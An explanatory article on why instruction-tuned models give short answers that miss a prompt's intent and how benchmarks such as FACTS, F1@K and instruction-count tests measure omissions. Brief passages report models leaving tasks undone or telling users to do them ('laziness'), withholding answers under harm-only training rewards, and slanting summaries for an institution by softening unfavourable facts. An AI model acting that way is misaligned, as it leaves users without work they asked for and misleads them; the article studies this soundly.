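# Short answers that miss the intent of a prompt: why instruction-tuned models give them and how evaluations detect them

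## What does it mean for a short answer to miss the intent of a prompt?

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers train some of these models further to act as assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which respond to prompts that people type. Sometimes a response is short and entirely true but leaves out part of what the person asked for.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test prompts, that checks whether a model's answers stay faithful to a document supplied with the prompt. In the paper's example, the document is a research report on renewable energy, full of statistics and case studies, and the user asks for a summary of the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. The reply is a single sentence that praises wind energy as renewable and clean, then adds that "it has some challenges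 too." The paper offers this reply as an illustration and does not attribute it to any particular model.

The user asked for both advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, but the reply names only two advantages, which most people could have supplied without the report, and no disadvantages. Jacovi and colleagues fault it for leaving out specifics such as cost-effectiveness, geographic limitations and effects on wildlife, and for ignoring the word "key", which asked for a selection of what matters most. The remark about challenges tells the user little, because anyone who asks for the disadvantages of wind energy already assumes that there are some. Similarly, in a companion example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." Both users still have to read the document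 themselves, which is what they wanted the model to do for them.

A fact-checker would pass both replies because neither makes a false or unsupported claim. Jacovi and colleagues therefore added a filter to their benchmark that disqualifies replies like these as "ineligible".

### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. They first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model only continues text. It might answer the wind-energy request, or it might add four more questions about wind energy, because questions often come in lists.

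Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect requests paired with good responses written by people or other models, and train the model to imitate those responses. Usually, people or automatic graders then compare or score several responses to the same request, and further training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process teaches the model to answer completely only to the extent that the example responses are complete and the graders reward completeness.

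Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead. This is a large language model (LLM) that receives a request, another model's response and grading instructions, and returns a verdict. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies because models tend to rate their own output too highly.

### Request, constraint, intent, coverage

The request is the task the user wants done, including any parts the user implies but doesn't state. A constraint is a condition on the form or content of the response, such as a word limit or a banned word. In one prompt from the FACTS Grounding set, the user asks which famous economists are mentioned in a document that compares economic systems. The instructions require headed sections, each with an explanation in exactly three bullet points. A response could meet these constraints without naming any economists.

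Intent is what the user needs from the response, as far as the prompt and its context show it. People rarely state it on its own. In another FACTS Grounding prompt, the user mentions a sister in New York, the sister's dog and a fascination with tall buildings before asking how window-washing robots work and what they mean for the people who do that job now. The intent is to get answers to both questions, and incidental details such as the dog are not part of it.

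Coverage, or completeness, is the share of the required content that a response supplies. An omission is required content that the response leaves out. A third prompt in the set asks for a pregnancy study's results on three kinds of complications: obstetric, fetal and neonatal. A response that reports only the obstetric and fetal results covers two of the three parts and omits the neonatal results.

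A response does not have to contain everything relevant. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) use a set of questions about images. For each question, human annotators list the relevant facts and mark which are essential. One question shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what it is and what year it was introduced. The annotators listed five facts and marked two as essential, the locomotive's identity and the year 1949. The museum where it stands, the number across its front and its orange paint are non-essential, so a response can omit all three without reducing its coverage. The paper's sample response runs to several lines and includes the museum, but it gets the year wrong and so covers only one of the two essential facts.

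An answer can therefore be short and complete, or long and incomplete. Suppose a user pastes in meeting minutes and asks, "What did we decide, and who has to do what by when?" The minutes record two decisions and two tasks, each with a name and a deadline. Here are three possible replies.

- "You moved the launch to 12 May and dropped the print brochure. Ana calls the printer by Friday; Tom updates the website by 1 May."
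- "You moved the launch to 12 May and shared out the follow-up work."
- Four paragraphs that retell the discussion in order, with the arguments for and against the brochure and both decisions, and that close by observing that everyone left with clear next steps.

The 25-word reply is concise because it supplies all four items in few words. The 13-word reply is just as true but incomplete, because it leaves out the brochure, both names, both tasks and both deadlines. The four paragraphs cover more than the 13-word reply because they include both decisions, but Ana and Tom still do not know what they have to do. Shortening the four paragraphs or padding the 13-word reply with background would not help.

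### Short replies that are something else

A short reply can leave a request undone without being an incomplete answer in this sense, most clearly when it is a refusal. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. A user demands a YES or NO on whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. The reply that OpenAI approves breaks the format, openly declines to answer, and explains that either answer could disclose private information. A model that answered the harmless half of a request and silently dropped the rest would be different, because the user could not tell that anything had been held back.

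An answer that admits "I don't know" is also open about its gap. OpenAI advised that a model without enough confidence should look the matter up, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. It should also leave out nonessential details it is unsure of. Some gaps are therefore deliberate, and whether they count as omissions depends on which details one considers essential, a judgment Cheng's annotators also have to make.

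A model that asks a clarifying question delays the task until it knows what the user wants. When a user asks for code to be "more efficient", OpenAI's example of a good reply asks whether the user means time or space. The company encouraged such questions only in live conversation. When another program will use the output, nobody can answer, so the model should go ahead despite some ambiguity.

Finally, a response may be cut off by a token limit. The software that runs a model caps the number of tokens in a response, and the text stops at the cap, often mid-sentence, when the model would have continued. In an incomplete answer, the model ends the text itself, usually with a sentence that reads like an ending. Anyone counting unfinished responses has to distinguish these two cases.

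### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior", is the most detailed public evidence here of what a developer wants. The first version, from 2024, already contained a tension between thoroughness and efficiency. One default in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* is "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", which leaves open what to do when the two conflict.

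By October 2025 OpenAI had added that it wanted longer answers for complicated topics (such as quantum mechanics and the small claims court), step-by-step advice and anything that needs nuance or sensitivity. It wanted shorter ones for chat, simple factual questions and users who are trying out ideas. In its worked examples, if a user asks for the capital of France, a single sentence that names Paris is right, and three sentences about French culture that get to Paris at the end are a violation. If a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, a single sentence that estimates about 100 is a violation, labelled "Missing explanation". The approved reply opens with the same sentence and then explains the assumptions behind the estimate. Both one-sentence replies are under ten words long, so OpenAI cannot have been judging them by length.

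In an example similar to the wind-energy case, a user needs a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day, and the model offers "40% off on baked goods this Mother's Day!" This is a tweet that announces the discount, but OpenAI marks it as a violation because it "Repeats what the user provided". The user already had the facts and wanted the model to do the writing.

OpenAI asked the model to follow explicit instructions while "reasonably addressing implied intent", without overstepping. In one example, a user asks for type annotations on a short function that contains a bug. In a chat, the reply should add the annotations and point out the bug without fixing it. If a developer has asked for the modified code and nothing else, mentioning the bug would be an error, so the approved reply only adds the annotations.

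OpenAI has since published a reorganized version of the Spec, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company writes that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and also understand human intentions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reads this as a request to grasp what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. The revision puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. The 2025 examples are therefore good evidence of where OpenAI drew the line a year earlier, but weaker evidence of its current rules on length.

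The change may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He reports that, under the new text, the model should cover all its bases, where possible, when a question is ambiguous, which if anything encourages fuller answers. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue, but that contrast concerns the form of the guidance and doesn't settle how long answers should be.

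These are all statements of aim. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Why intent is partly a judgement

Two people could send the same prompt asking how many piano tuners work in Chicago and want different answers. Someone settling a bet over dinner probably wants a number, so "about 100" will do. A student practising estimation questions for a job interview wants the assumptions, so the same reply is close to useless. OpenAI marks the bare number as a violation, which assumes the user is more like the student. That seems reasonable, since a reader can't judge an estimate without seeing its basis, but it may be wrong for some users.

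Context makes a model more likely to infer correctly what a person wants. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's current Model Spec has a new subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform that inference. But more context also gives a model more grounds for overruling the person. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail people in cases they did not anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

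An example in the 2025 Spec shows how hard it can be to judge whether a reply misses the intent of a prompt. A user who is tired of missing out on promotions plans to quit the next day and asks for help with a resignation letter. The user had previously named saving for a home and a stable income as top priorities. OpenAI approves a reply that holds off on the letter and raises the savings goal first, and it marks a professional resignation letter as a violation. A grader who considered only the request would reverse the two verdicts, and many users would agree with that grader.

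Most requests have a clearer intent than that one. Someone who asks for the disadvantages of wind energy almost certainly wants to know what they are and would not be satisfied with an answer that said only that it has some.

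## How does an incomplete answer differ from an incorrect one?

An incorrect answer contains a false claim, while an incomplete answer leaves out true information that the request called for. Medical researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) applies the distinction to language models that advise physicians. Its benchmark starts from 100 real cases in which a physician wrote to a specialist for advice. A model makes an error of commission when it recommends an inappropriate action, and an error of omission when it leaves out an appropriate one.

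Errors of commission lower precision, the share of a response's claims that are correct, and errors of omission lower recall, the standard measure also called coverage. Suppose the renewable energy report in the wind-energy example contains three key advantages and three key disadvantages, and "renewable" and "clean" are two of the advantages. The one-sentence reply then has a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%.

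A response that recommends nothing can't contain an error of commission. Wu and colleagues scored such a "Do Nothing" response as a baseline and found that it could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. The models they tested could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

A single mistake can also make an answer both incorrect and incomplete. The model that gave the wrong year for the Mexican locomotive made a false claim and left out the right year.

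Incomplete and incorrect answers need different remedies. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. When choosing which examinations a patient needed, the models omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong. When classifying how far the cancer had spread, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. Fuller answers would help with the first task. They would do little for the second, because the models nearly always gave a classification but often misapplied the rules.

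Asking for fuller answers can also make them less faithful to the source material. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their standard prompt with a detailed checklist, decision quality rose in 28 of the 30 models, by a median of about two points out of 100. However, responses also became less faithful to the patient's record in 28 of the 30.

### Why strict fact-checking rewards saying less

In FACTS Grounding, a judge marks a response as accurate only if the prompt and its document support every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole response, so long answers have more chances to fail because they usually make more claims.

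Suppose a response makes n claims, and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The response passes only if all n are correct, so its chance of passing is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(pass) = pⁿ

With p = 0.98, a response with 3 claims passes 94% of the time and a response with 30 claims passes 55% of the time, even though the individual claims are equally reliable. Each extra claim multiplies the chance of passing by 0.98, and the rule gives no credit for how useful the claim is to the user. A response with no checkable claims always passes, since p⁰ = 1. The eligibility filter that Jacovi and colleagues added closes this loophole.

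The derivation assumes that errors are independent and that p stays the same as answers get longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give evidence on both assumptions in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies and descriptions of other subjects, varied the requested length from 100 to 500 words, and checked each fact against Wikipedia and, if that failed, Google Search.

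In the biographies, errors were close to independent. The correlation between errors in adjacent facts was about 0.1, and near zero for facts further apart. When the researchers planted a false first sentence in each biography, such as one with a wrong birth date, the rest of the text was about as accurate as before. If errors had clustered strongly, the all-or-nothing rule would have penalized long answers less, because it scores a response with five errors the same as a response with one.

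The second assumption is wrong in a way that strengthens the incentive. Precision in the descriptions fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500 words. Even at 96.9%, a response with 30 claims passes only 39% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to "facts exhaustion", in which the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then turns to less reliable details.

Grading by average precision removes the exponent but still favours the short answer. A response with four correct claims out of four scores 100%, and one with 18 out of 20 scores 90%, although the second contains more than four times as many correct claims.

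A training reward that penalizes only false claims would create the same incentive. Gringras (2026) makes this argument about medical advice in *IatroBench*, comparing it to defensive medicine, in which doctors order too many tests because they fear being sued over a missed one. If training penalizes harmful statements heavily and missing information hardly at all, an unsure model does best by declining to answer. Gringras therefore scores harm from what a response says (commission, 0 to 3) separately from harm from what it leaves out (omission, 0 to 4). Claude Opus averaged 0.16 for commission and 0.79 for omission, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 and 1.13, so a benchmark that scored only commission would rank GPT-5.2 as safer.

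This is weaker evidence about training than it may appear, because GPT-5.2's omission score includes empty outputs, nearly all of which hit a token limit, and some of the other omissions are open refusals. Gringras also predicted that the gap between what models tell doctors and what they tell patients, which is one sign of withholding, would grow with the amount of safety training. The data, from only five models, did not support this.

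### F1@K, and who chooses K

Wei and colleagues proposed an early repair in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their metric, F1@K, combines precision with a rough measure of recall. K is the number of correct facts that a response must contain to earn full recall. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopt the metric and set out the formula. If S is the number of claims in a response that the evidence supports, then:

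- Precision: P = S / (number of claims made)
- Recall: R = S / K, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. Here are four possible responses with K = 20.

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 claims, 4 supported | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
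| 20 claims, 18 supported | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40 claims, 36 supported | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 20 claims, 20 supported, all about advantages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The repair works in the first two rows, where the fuller answer now scores much higher than the short one. The other two rows show its limits. The response with 40 claims scores higher even though it contains four false claims instead of two. The last response gets a perfect score even if the user also asked for disadvantages, because the metric counts supported facts regardless of which ones they are.

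The evaluator chooses K, and the choice can change the results a great deal. In *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. For each type of task, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested. This is convenient, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models are tested. If all the models left out the same material, K would fall and none would lose points for the omission. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), Jafari, Allan and Iyyer object to K on these grounds and add that the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants.

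*FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100, a high value that is reasonable because its prompts ask for as many details and examples as possible. A concise answer to a simple question would get a low score with the same K.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, raise the more practical problem that F1@K does not identify the missing facts. A developer learns that a response fell short by 16 facts, but not which ones. Researchers still use the metric despite these objections, partly because it is easy to compute. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it on the grounds that nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer should contain.

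Much of the later work still tries to list the facts a complete answer would contain, at least for a particular set of sources. *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of facts in a reference set that the response states or implies. Dejl and colleagues draw the reference facts from a collection of texts about the question. They tested elaborate methods that split the texts into single statements and match them one by one, and a simpler method that asks a language model what the response left out. The simpler method did surprisingly well, though it was less robust and gave less detail.

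Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents, extract facts from them, and have an LLM judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its importance to the topic. The ratings serve as weights, so missing a central fact lowers the score more than missing a minor one. They conclude that current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. Their unweighted results are more mixed. Precision was higher for all six models on two of the three sets of prompts, but recall was higher for three of the six on the third.

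A fixed list doesn't suit every question. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, two good answers may have no dish in common. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold in such cases, such as at least two dishes from a list of seven. Each checklist item scores 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if the response partly meets it, 0 if it is missing and −2 if the response contradicts it. The score is then divided by a total in which contradicted items count double.

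A response that meets eight of ten equally important checklist items scores 8/10, or 0.80, if it omits the other two, and (8 − 4)/(8 + 4), or 0.33, if it gets them wrong. An omission therefore lowers the score less than an error does. If a model with two items missing attempts one of them, its score rises to 0.90 if it is right and falls to 0.55 if it is wrong, so the attempt raises the expected score only if the model is at least 72% likely to be right. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the attempt would never raise the score. The best of the 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29.2% of the items and contradicted 4.1%.

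### Separate verdicts for coverage and contradiction

Anyone who combines omissions and false claims into a single score has to decide how many omissions are as bad as one false claim. In FACTS Multimodal, a set of about 1,500 questions about images, Cheng and colleagues report the two separately. An LLM judge gives each response two verdicts. Coverage is whether the response includes the essential facts that human annotators listed, and No-Contradiction is whether it avoids contradicting the annotators' facts, common knowledge and the image. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both.

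Non-essential facts count only toward the second verdict, where a response fails if it gets one wrong. In one example, a model describes a mural of the letters A to I and covers all four essential facts. It fails on contradiction because it says the artist's signature is in white text in the corner of the mural, when the signature is in black text below the mural. An error in an extra detail can therefore still make a response fail, as it does under the all-or-nothing rule, but a response can no longer pass by leaving out the essential facts.

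A response can pass the Coverage verdict even if it omits some essential facts. The judge works out what percentage of the essential facts the response covers, and Cheng and colleagues convert this to a pass or a fail with a threshold of 0.5, so a response with three essential facts out of four passes. A coverage score of 60% means that 60% of responses passed, not that models supplied 60% of the essential facts.

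To validate the judge, human raters marked the same essential facts as supported or unsupported. The judge's percentages had a rank correlation of 0.64 with theirs, where 1 means that both ranked the responses in the same order and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated. After the threshold turned the percentages into passes and fails, the judge's verdicts had a macro F1 of 72.3 out of 100 against the human verdicts. Macro F1 applies the earlier formula to passes and fails separately, then averages the two scores.

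That is moderate agreement, and the judge tended to be stricter than the humans. It caught 82.6% of the responses that humans considered incomplete, but humans would have passed about a third of the responses it failed. The published rates imply that humans passed about 56% of the validation responses and the judge about 44%. The coverage scores on the leaderboard are therefore probably somewhat too low. They are more useful for comparing models, provided the judge is equally strict with all of them.

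The results from December 2025 show what a single score can hide.

| Model | Coverage | No-Contradiction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |

The accuracy scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are within the margin of error, about ±3.5 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often and GPT-5 contradicted them less often. Someone who will check every claim anyway might prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro, while someone who can't check might prefer GPT-5. More coverage doesn't always go with more contradictions. Grok 4's coverage, 57.8%, was nearly the same as GPT-5's, but only 32.0% of its responses were free of contradictions.

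### True answers that mislead

Some omissions can mislead a reader as much as a false claim would. The 13-word reply about the meeting minutes left out the decision to drop the print brochure. People normally take an answer to "What did we decide?" as a full list, so the user may well conclude that the brochure is going ahead, even though that claim isn't in the reply.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the term "paltering" for technically true statements that mislead by intentionally leaving out key context. Intent is hard for a grader to judge from the text alone. *Truth and Deception* (2026), a work of economic theory, notes that under consumer-protection law a statement can mislead through omission or selective emphasis without being false. It also describes a view of deception that depends on whether the person would have acted differently if fully informed, rather than on intent. By that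 test, the missing brochure matters because the user might send it to the printer, while a missing remark about the weather would not.

A precision score can't detect such an answer. A coverage check can, if someone listed the missing fact as essential. But a response can mention every fact and still leave the wrong impression. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. They asked for a summary twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution that wanted, say, more people to sign up.

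The institution's goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Even for the most affected model, Llama 3.1 8B, the balance shifted by the equivalent of one fact in about eleven summaries. Instead, the models tended to put favourable facts earlier and soften unfavourable ones, for example by changing a cost of up to $8,900 to "just $8,900". But with only six facts to summarize, there was little need to leave any out, so the result is limited evidence of what the models would omit from a 50-page report.

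### When the source covers only part of the question

Missing content shouldn't count against a response when the source doesn't contain it, because supplying it would be an error. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small pilot study of this problem, conducted in November 2026. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for admission, what English test score is necessary, and whether an average of 70% is enough. If the reference material covers only two of these questions, a good response answers those two and says that it can't answer the third.

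The pilot has 30 cases, each with a three-part question, and a judge gives a separate verdict on each part because the right behaviour differs between parts. Mohammadi tested two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt only supplied the reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material, and to say so where it did not cover something, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The instruction had little effect on whether the models answered the parts that were covered. Llama 3.1 8B left 7% of them unanswered, up from 1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 left none unanswered.

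These verdicts measure whether the model stayed within its material, which is only part of what the student needs. A claim that the material doesn't support counts as an error even if it is true. When the material doesn't cover part of a question, skipping that part and saying "I don't know" both count as correct, although only the second tells the student that this part is still unanswered.

Ordinary precision metrics can also wrongly penalize a response for saying that information is missing. Mohammadi applied a widely used one, RAGAS faithfulness, to 20 responses. None received a perfect score, not even the five in which Mohammadi had found no unsupported claims. The metric counts "I don't have that information" as a claim that the source material doesn't support, which lowers the score.

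After the models received the added instruction, most of their remaining errors overstated the source text. One source said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, and the answer said that the score needed is 6.5. Another said that many job sites prohibit bots, and the answer was "No". In both cases the model shortened the text by dropping a qualifier ("most" or "many"), which turned a true statement into an unsupported one.

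Errors of this kind are hard to grade. Under the final grading rules, Mohammadi's labels for the instructed models matched the first judge's on 20 of 30 parts, and most disagreements were over whether an answer had added something to the material. When a stronger judge graded the same responses, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2% to 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 8% to 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of judge also affected the comparison between the models. Without the added instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly according to the first judge, but the second judge found no clear difference. The pilot can't settle which judge was right, because it had only 30 cases and one person wrote both the rules and the labels.

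## How often do models leave part of a request undone?

In late 2023, people who used ChatGPT for work began to complain that it had become lazy. Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, described entrepreneurs and technology executives who said OpenAI's best models refused some prompts or told them how to do the task themselves. Many people complained about incomplete code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*.

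OpenAI (2023) replied on X on 8 December that it had not updated GPT-4 since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". In a follow-up post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, it said that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice such patterns. Seven weeks later it released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024) described as more thorough at tasks like code generation and "intended to reduce cases of “laziness” where the model doesn’t complete a task". In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*).

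OpenAI therefore accepted that the problem existed, but did not say in these statements how often it occurred. We can't work out the rate from the complaints either. One person who replied to OpenAI's first post asked whether users were expecting more or trying a wider range of tasks. Measuring the rate requires a fixed set of requests and a count of what each response left out.

### A small test of "laziness"

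Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, counted what models left undone on three prompts. GPT-4o missed two of the five topics in a question about quantum mechanics. Asked for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, it gave five and didn't say that the list was short. Asked for a 1,000-word essay on the economics of climate change, it wrote 326 words. A DeepSeek model wrote 130 words for the same essay.

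These are clear omissions, but three prompts are too few to estimate a rate, and the models are now old. The coverage scores are also unreliable, because Ma and Liu calculated them mainly by searching for expected keywords. The list with five of eight items scored 0.90, although a simple count gives 0.63.

Ma and Liu also ran each prompt in a "detailed" mode, in which GPT-4o's essay grew to 988 words. The model was evidently able to write an essay of about the right length. But the detailed mode added an instruction to be exhaustive and also raised the temperature, which makes word choice more random, so it is unclear which change made the essay longer. The mode didn't lengthen every response, as GPT-4o's list of challenges shrank slightly, from 299 words to 269. Ma and Liu suspect that training made the models favor short responses, but they did not test this.

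### Why more requirements mean more omissions

Even a model that rarely misses a single requirement will often miss one in a long list. The arithmetic is the same as for the claims in a long answer under strict fact-checking. If the model meets each of k requirements with probability q, independently of the others, then:

P(all met) = qᵏ

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All 5 met | All 10 met | All 20 met |
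|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

A model that meets 90% of requirements sounds dependable, but it would leave something undone in about two out of three ten-part requests.

As instructions are added, the share of responses that meet all of them falls faster than the formula predicts for a fixed q. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models the same writing tasks with one to ten added instructions, such as including a keyword or using bullet points. In one set of results, checked by a program, 57.4% of responses met all the instructions when there were five, and 21.3% did when there were ten. The five-instruction result implies a q of about 0.895, which predicts that 33% of responses would meet all ten. The measured 21.3% implies a q of about 0.86, so each instruction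 was harder to meet in the longer list. The pass rate also depends on the grader. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, passed 65.7% of the responses with ten instructions, about three times as many as the program.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran a larger test on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. Each prompt combined up to 12 of 36 kinds of constraint, all checked by programs. The models met a single constraint about 71% of the time. With eight constraints, they met each one 41% of the time on average, and all eight 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but it failed more than half of the prompts once they had seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus failed more than half once they had six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

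Vasileva also tested the assumption that constraints fail independently. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation between failures was only 0.067, so independence is a good approximation for most pairs. It doesn't hold when two constraints depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences also tends to break an acrostic that runs through the sentences, and the correlation between those two failures was 0.50.

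A model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. When Vasileva gave three models five tries at each prompt and counted any success, the share of prompts fully met rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points. If the tries had been independent, it would have risen by 51 to 54.

The formula can also be misleading when q is an average over different models. With Vasileva's 41%, it gives less than 0.1% for eight constraints, far below the measured 5.7%. Much of the gap probably comes from the averaging. For example, if one model meets 90% of constraints and another meets 10%, their average is 50%, and the formula gives 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. But the first model would meet all eight constraints 43% of the time and the second almost never, so the true average for the pair is about 22%.

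Requirements also sometimes conflict, as when a user asks for a short answer with an example of every point. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that conflict and tension increase as the number of instructions grows, and that they explain an important part of the decline. Conflict can't be the whole explanation, because Harada and Vasileva both screened out incompatible combinations and still found a decline.

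Most of Vasileva's constraints concern form, such as a paragraph count or a forbidden letter, and a response can break these without omitting any content. The constraint that comes closest to measuring omissions requires the response to include certain words. Models included all the required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 80% of the time across all prompts. The drop was much larger for constraints on sentence or paragraph counts.

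### Omitted and altered keywords

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, separated omissions from other errors. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. They counted a missing word as an omission and a variant, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability", as a modification.

With 50 keywords, GPT-4o altered about six and omitted about three. With 500, it omitted 14 for every one it altered. The published accuracy figures and error ratios imply these approximate counts for reports with 500 keywords:

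| Model | Included | Altered | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 345 | 19 | 136 |
| o3 (high effort) | 314 | 26 | 160 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 28 | 395 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34 | 13 | 453 |

All four models altered fewer than 30 words, so nearly all the difference between them comes from omissions. Position in the list also mattered, most of all at around 150 to 200 keywords, where models typically missed more words from the last third than from the first. Jaroslawicz and colleagues repeated any run that produced a refusal, a bare list of words or an incoherent report, so these counts leave out some of the worst failures.

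Newer models do much better on this test. The monitoring company Arize repeated it in May 2026, and its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that current models included essentially all 500 words. Arize then extended the lists to thousands of words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. At 5,000, Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half, while GPT-5.5 included 99%.

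GPT-5.5 can include 99% of 5,000 required words but fails most prompts with seven of Vasileva's constraints. One reason is that the scoring differs. A report with 99% of the words still lacks 50 of them, and would fail if it had to contain every one. The other reason is that a model can include a word wherever it fits, but has to keep track of a sentence count or a forbidden letter throughout the response. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on the kind of instruction and how the response is scored.

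On the longest lists, some models failed in ways that a count of missing words would not show. Arize found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote part of the report and then explained that it could not fit in the rest, so the user at least knew the report was unfinished.

### Instruction capacity

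Two recent papers try to measure how many rules a model can follow. In *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), the model copies out a meaningless text and replaces certain words according to a list of rules. A program can check the word at every position, and the model can't guess the right word from context because the text has no meaning. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

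A month later, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) extended the test to seven smaller models and separated three kinds of error. A model may lose its place in the text, for instance by skipping a passage, keep its place but apply a rule wrongly, or change a word that no rule covers. Only skipped text is an omission in the ordinary sense, and the earlier paper's single score combined it with wrongly applied rules.

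The November paper puts the capacities of seven models, including GPT-4o mini, at 10 to 36 rules. It now defines capacity as the number of rules at which a model applies half of them correctly. GPT-4o mini's capacity should be higher under this easier standard than the 37 or 38 rules measured earlier at 95%, but it is at most 36. Kutomanov changed both the statistical model and the errors that count, so the capacities are better for comparing models within one paper than as fixed limits.

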